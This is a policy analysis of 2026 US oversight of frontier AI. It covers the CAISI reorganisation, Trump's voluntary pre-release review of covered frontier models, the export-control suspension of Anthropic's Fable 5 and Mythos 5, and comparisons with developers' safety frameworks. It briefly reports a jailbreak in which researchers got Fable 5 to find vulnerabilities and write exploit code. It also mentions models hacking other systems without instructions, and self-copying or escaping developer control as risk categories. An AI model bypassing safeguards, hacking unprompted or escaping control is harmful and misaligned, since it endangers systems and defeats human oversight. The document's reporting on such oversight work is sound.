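By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported the switch in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, and noted that some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate. The mandate on NIST's page is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". The new name does not mean that the centre tests only systems more intelligent than people.

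Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly director of CAISI for four days in April 2026 before officials pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The White House was meanwhile taking a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House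 official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That same month, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a centre with the president's attention might get a company to fix a dangerous model faster than an obscure office in NIST could, but would also find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the administration.

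Outsiders have had little to judge by, because the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Other publications have continued, including October guidance on AI agents and a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which NIST lists as open for comment until 22 February 2027. The institute had recommended uplift studies in its January 2025 draft on misuse, so that idea has apparently outlasted the earlier draft.

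The centre's more obvious constraint is its budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. That has to cover tests of American and Chinese models, technical guidance, work with other agencies and international negotiations.

On 25 June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Until Congress passes such a bill, a Commerce Secretary can reshape the centre much as Lutnick did in 2025.

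Obernolte himself called that amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which would have increased the six-year total from $120 million to $600 million, and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right figures. Even the larger sum would only have been an authorisation, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

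## Covered frontier models and the 2026 pre-release review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June to that announcement. The order set up a voluntary government review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a separate law to restrict two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline.

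### What the order set up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to design the review and required them to consult White House officials and NIST. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

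Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities and includes a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. The order leaves the determination to the director of the NSA. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take this to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

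The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could take three steps:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

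The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", not to the public. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* is among the accounts that get this wrong. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, government access could begin on 2 August, almost two months before the public launch. The order sets no minimum length for government access or for the partner-only period, so a company could also offer the government three days and release the model publicly soon after its partners received it.

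An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warned that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. He also wanted the framework to make clear how a company should act on the government's findings. The order does not cover this. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the same omission.

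Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence or preclearance requirement. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that not participating could hurt their chances of winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

### How it differs from Biden's order

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
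|---|---|---|
| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangerous abilities named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Practical trigger | Computing power used in training | Result on a classified benchmark |
| What the government receives | Reports, including the company's own test results | Access to the model |
| Developer's obligation | Compulsory reporting | None |
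| In charge | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the determination left to the NSA's director |

Measuring capability directly avoids the main weakness of Biden's computing threshold, which could miss a small but dangerous model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark "a sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order and says a later government could build compulsory rules on the benchmark.

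Officials can only run a benchmark on a model that exists, whereas Biden's order required companies to report training they were still planning. The 2026 access window also depends on a planned release. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff might therefore never enter that window, although it could still ask whether the model was covered. O'Brien wanted the NSA to explicitly include such models, because companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them.

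Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers. The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker, because a developer cannot plan for a threshold it does not know. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the benchmark as one that industry may use to assess its own models, so some companies may learn more than the public. Levi and colleagues suggested that developers make sure they have staff with security clearances.

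The focus on cyber capabilities leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI was already testing for under its own agreements. Bearman thought the government should also consider CBRN capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research when deciding which models to cover. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

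Putting security agencies in charge has advantages for testing, since the NSA knows far more about real cyberattacks than the Commerce Department does. But an agency that tests a model's hacking ability under the order may also want to use the model. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

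NSPM-11 requires the AI systems these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include joint testing. These provisions cover the government's own use of AI and the protection of models from theft, and do not add a test that a model must pass before public release.

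### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

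At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The suspension was broader than Commerce's restriction, but the restriction left Anthropic little practical choice.

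Bloomberg published the letter four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce cited two legal provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act**, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
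- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations**, which covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Export-control law, rather than Trump's order of 2 June, was the legal basis for requiring a licence. The order's ban on licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that departments already have by law, so the administration could promise a voluntary review and still require a licence.

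It is doubtful that export-control law reached this far. Fable 5's users send requests over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS treated remote use of software as outside its export rules in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

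The government's best reply may be that foreign developers could acquire some of Fable 5's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument weak because people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. The letter's scope was also a problem, because it relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

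Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. This was an argument about marginal risk, measured against a baseline that included rival models. Anthropic's 2023 policy had excluded rival models from the baseline. That exclusion would have made the argument much harder to use, although the policy dealt with whether a whole model was dangerous, while Anthropic was now judging how serious one flaw in its safeguards was.

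Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute, but complained that this directive was neither transparent nor fair. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the BIS under secretary, said such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences.

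The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had reported. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong.

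In its letter of 30 June, Commerce also cited promises from Anthropic as a basis for lifting the controls. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of either model and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these promises. The obligations Anthropic accepted under threat of a licence requirement resembled those other companies could choose to accept under Trump's order.

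### OpenAI's limited release

On the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but it limited the launch at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

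OpenAI did not call this request an order. It said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. But the company made its decision two weeks after a competitor had lost its newest products overnight. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every frontier developer and that the government now had a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on 26 June.

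Their argument is persuasive about June 2026, when a company that refused a request had reason to expect a letter from Commerce, regardless of the promises in Trump's order. The argument proves less about the later framework, which did not yet exist. OpenAI called its limited launch a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Clear published terms on what the government would ask for and when it would stop could have reduced the pressure on companies.

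Trump's administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days of their release, although the White House had contrasted his approach with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Biden's reporting requirement gave officials no power to take a model off the market.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the departments finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, the administration presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), those attending agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it would stop companies from sharing those models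 with foreign governments.

Most of what is public comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings. They described these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Developers keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit employees' access and record who uses it.
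- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

If this account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. Its "national security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities. It also exempts open models, which the order does not. That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but not an open one. Officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

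The secrecy also favours large companies. Developers outside the meetings cannot easily decide whether to join a programme whose terms they have not seen. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the White House to publish the framework. National security could justify hiding the benchmark's tasks, but it is a poor reason to hide how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

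Nobody outside the programme can yet judge how well it works. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The government does not appear to have named any participants or any models reviewed under the framework, or to have published any results. GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of government involvement in a launch, but its limited release came before the framework was finished.

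### Where the review came from

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble tasks in Biden's, but does not say which. Levi and colleagues see continuity with the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Some of the resemblance to developers' policies may therefore come from the government's own earlier work. The table lists the main parts of the review and their possible sources.

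| Part of the 2026 review | Developers' counterpart | Government counterpart | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability threshold | OpenAI's "high" rating, 2023 | Cyber example in Biden's definition, 2023 | Unclear, because the threshold is secret |
| Government testing before release | Outside tests of GPT-4 and Claude, by 2023 | US AISI agreements, 2024 | Developers' practice, which the government had already adopted |
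| Early access for defenders | Project Glasswing, 2026 | NIST AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025 | Probably both |
| Classified cyber tests involving the NSA | None published | Biden's national security memorandum, October 2024 | National security practice |

The federal threshold resembles a developer safety framework more closely than anything in Biden's order did. Officials test what a model can do and treat it differently if it scores high enough. OpenAI had used this structure for cyberattack capabilities since 2023, but its rating also determined whether the company could release the model. A model that crosses the federal threshold only becomes eligible for a voluntary review, so the government adopted at most the capability test, without the restriction on release.

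Government and industry practice on early access for defenders developed almost together. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for the ten weeks before 30 June as officials developed the approach in the order, which means the work began around 21 April, six weeks before Trump signed. Its account is direct evidence that a developer had a chance to influence the text, although it comes from the developer and does not identify any provision that Anthropic suggested.

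The release of Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners came a week after the order, so it cannot have been the order's source. The shared phrase "trusted partners" is weak evidence of borrowing from developers, because OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 also came after the order and may have used the government's term. Seventeen months before the order, a NIST draft that did not depend on Mythos had suggested giving defenders a head start. Computer-security researchers had long followed a similar principle by telling a software maker about a flaw privately before announcing it publicly. Officials therefore did not need to get the idea from Anthropic, though Anthropic probably showed them that it was urgent and workable.

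National security practice explains the rest of the design better than borrowing from developers does. Keeping benchmarks secret, leaving a decision to the NSA's director and selecting recipients are all familiar ways of handling sensitive technology. The Congressional Research Service compares the treatment of covered models to that of sensors and lasers under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

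Developers may have more influence over how officials respond to flaws in safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. If officials adopted the scale, they would be assessing companies' products with a standard those companies helped write.

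In September, Trump turned to the companies' internal controls. He and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
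2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These measures resemble developers' frameworks more than the June order does. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for reports to its board, and OpenAI's promised independent audits. The accord also covers models that hack other systems without instructions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed such incidents. But the accord, like the July 2023 commitments, is a joint text of the White House and the companies, so its resemblance to their policies is weak evidence that the government borrowed from any one of them.

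Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord created no regulatory requirements. None of its four layers involves government testing, so a company could follow all of them without submitting a model for the review Trump set up in June.

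## Whether government guidance should start from developers' own practice

When NIST began writing guidance on dangerous models, the developers had most of the experience of building and testing them. NIST drew partly on the companies' frameworks. In a comment on the July 2024 draft, Schuett and four colleagues at GovAI urged it to go further, recommending that developers of the most capable models adopt a safety framework of the kind companies had promised in Seoul. They expected more companies to follow guidance that matched existing commitments, because complying would cost less.

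The general case for starting from developers' practice has four premises:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about their models.
2. What they already do shows what is feasible.
3. If the government uses the companies' terms, outsiders can compare one company with another.
4. The government can correct the faults in whatever it copies.

If all four are true, an agency that starts from developers' practice gets usable guidance sooner and loses little by it.

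### What developers know and what they stand to gain

A developer can test a model during training, change it before release and watch how people misuse it afterward, which gives it a view of the model that no outsider has. But the developer also earns money from the release, and the people who know the model best often decide whether to release it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

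Developers' knowledge also has limits. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that its capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

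Developers' knowledge is a good reason for an agency to borrow their testing methods, but a poor reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. An agency can do the first without the second. The US and British institutes did roughly this in 2024, when they adapted test designs from OpenAI and METR but ran the tests themselves. On some subjects, such as weapons, government specialists also have classified information that companies lack.

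### Feasible for one company or for all of them

There is solid evidence that some strict safeguards are practical. Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. The safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons, and some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

However, existing practice shows what a company will do while it competes with others. A company that stops work for three months may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, but if every company has to stop at the same time, none falls behind. Guidance based only on what companies do individually could therefore set standards that are too low.

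Anthropic's current policy illustrates the difference, because it lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could take over the work of large research teams, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that the model would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if used by a state-backed team or a malicious employee with full access. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

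A government could instead start from the second list, which was also written by a developer but describes what the developer thinks safety requires. Developers' practice can also show when a rule would require something that can't yet be done. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

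### Shared words, separate thresholds

Schuett and colleagues found the terminology in NIST's July 2024 draft inconsistent. NIST mostly wrote "capabilities of concern" where companies and researchers wrote "dangerous capabilities". It seemed to use "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably, and in one place "risk threshold" referred to the chance of theft instead of the harm that might follow. Schuett and colleagues suggested separate definitions for risk thresholds, capability thresholds, computing power thresholds and "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

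Common definitions make companies easier to compare only if the companies also measure similar things. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its framework tracked, but in September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Copying the way companies set thresholds would not solve this. Schuett and colleagues wrote that no best practice existed and that most developers seemed to use a "somewhat unstructured process". A company would describe possible threats, then define tiers of ability using risk thresholds and studies of how much a model helps people. The researchers still wanted NIST to recommend something similar, because abilities are easier to measure than harm. That is a reasonable choice between two weak methods, but it would have given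 official standing to a process that companies were still improvising.

The government could have set the missing common threshold. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the size and training conditions in Biden's definition, far too many for those conditions to identify the dangerous ones. They proposed reserving the most demanding practices for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. Neither NIST draft set a common threshold for dangerous abilities. The cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in 2026 includes one, but it is classified, so the public cannot use it to compare companies.

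### Correcting the copy

The federal record only partly supports the worry that an agency will copy the gaps in developers' frameworks. NIST added subjects that the frameworks had neglected, and the drafts' largest omission, models acting on their own, did not come from the frameworks.

One gap in the developers' frameworks did carry over to the NIST drafts and the testing agreements, which also left the final decision on release to the company. NIST could not have closed this gap by editing more carefully, because it had no regulatory powers.

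A developer's proposal can also omit what a government would need to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating the prerequisites for its evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. An agency that copied the list would still have to work out what to do first.

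One way to find such gaps is to borrow from older industries as well. Schuett and colleagues recommended safety cases, which are common in nuclear energy and aviation. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to defend the overall level of risk, not just show that it completed each step of a procedure. Anthropic drew on the same method when it revised its policy in October 2024, so a government and a developer could both have learned from engineers outside AI.

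Correction also takes continuing work. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between NIST's second draft in January 2025 and July 2026, while NIST published no third draft.

### How the frameworks changed

A more serious problem for the fourth premise is that companies have rewritten their policies. The table lists provisions of Anthropic's 2023 policy that had some counterpart in a federal text, whether or not officials borrowed them.

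| Subject | Anthropic, 2023 | Federal counterpart | Anthropic's later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Pause training until safeguards are ready | NIST: "adjust or halt" development | Since February 2026, promised delays only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Rivals' models | Left out of the comparison | NIST, January 2025: counted among attackers' existing tools | Anthropic may take them into account if it explains how |
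| Effort in testing | Count what a model can do after extra work costing under 1% of training | NIST: allow for the effort an attacker might make | Since October 2024, match the effort expected of attackers |
| Self-copying | Triggers stronger safeguards | Biden's order: a subject for reports | Since October 2024, a prompt for further testing |
| Frequency of assessment | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | NIST: "periodically", if forecasts are uncertain | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models |

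Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 safeguards into use. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, although both the White House commitments and NIST's drafts had asked companies to guard against insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at ASL-3 came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

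The promise to halt changed most. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The version of February 2026 replaced that with promises for particular situations. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two cases:

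- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

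Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but fell short on AI research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

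Anthropic's explanation is that one developer cannot control the risk from the whole industry. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace of development. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic's original promise to pause had ever been binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the change as the end of the company's core commitment. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.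 The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

The employee is right about the text, since the 2023 policy let the board change it. But officials can't rely much on a promise that a company can drop before it becomes hard to keep. Still, Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised. Some observers therefore went too far when they concluded, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The record suggests that such commitments are more reliable when keeping them is not too burdensome for the company.

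OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their commitments depend on what competitors did. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

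When a company revises its framework, federal guidance that has already copied the older rule does not change. NIST's advice to "adjust or halt" stayed in its second draft after Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. But officials do depend on companies when they tell each one to follow its own framework, as Schuett and colleagues recommended. A House bill from June 2026 has this weakness. It would require developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Outsiders would quickly learn if a developer weakened a promise, but publication alone would not restore the old one. California and New York have also passed laws that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

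The revisions also show how the government and developers could each wait for the other to act. NIST relied on companies to adopt its advice voluntarily, while Anthropic now says that its strictest recommendations would probably work best if a third party applied them to every relevant developer. The government could wait for companies to show that a halt is feasible, while each company waits for the government to impose binding rules on its rivals.

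### Influence in the other direction

Developers' frameworks drew on government ideas from the beginning, since Anthropic modelled its safety levels on federal biosafety levels. The evidence that NIST's later guidance changed a framework is much weaker. Anthropic's July 2026 policy refers to RAND's security levels and a California law but does not mention NIST or CAISI.

Two revisions resemble earlier federal advice. Anthropic replaced its 1% rule three months after NIST, in its first draft, advised developers to account for an attacker's efforts. But the reason Anthropic gave was that specific methods soon become outdated.

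The other resemblance concerns marginal risk. NIST counted existing models among an attacker's tools in January 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company argue that its models add relatively little to the risk other AI systems already pose. If Anthropic relies on that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its competitors compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, a check NIST did not suggest. Anthropic attributed the change to competition between developers, so the similarity is not good evidence that NIST influenced the policy.

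Federal testing has had a clearer effect on products than on policies, as when Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after government testers found weaknesses.

Federal inaction may have influenced Anthropic's policy more than any federal document did. Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and slow government action among its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments to require safeguards of everyone. When that did not happen, Anthropic changed the promises that depended on those requirements.

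### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In 2026 Anthropic went beyond supplying practices that officials might copy and drafted legislation. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the ideas in the company's June policy proposal into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices.

The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the developer if it did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds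 that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe set far higher thresholds, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not require the danger to be imminent.

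Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

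Bullock's criticism is especially strong because Anthropic sets stricter requirements than the bill does for reviewers of its own risk reports. Under its July 2026 policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. Officials would therefore have got more independent reviewers by copying the policy than by copying the bill.

The draft would also have prevented the Commerce Department from setting standards for a safe model and overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only Congress could then have strengthened the rules. The fourth premise depends on agencies being able to correct what the government copied from developers, and they would have lost that power for this part of the law.

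Cimino defended the purpose of the draft but accepted some of the criticism. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, with protection against abuse of a substantial power, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses that power. He said the draft took its harm thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators.

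Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. Even in workplace safety, one of Cimino's comparisons, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. The suspension of Fable 5 in June supports both men to some extent, because it showed that the government could already act within hours and could do so on doubtful legal grounds.

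The main rival to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Hashim favoured the FRONTIER Act on the two central points, because it sets requirements for evaluators and would make a dangerous model easier to block, but thought Anthropic's draft better on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

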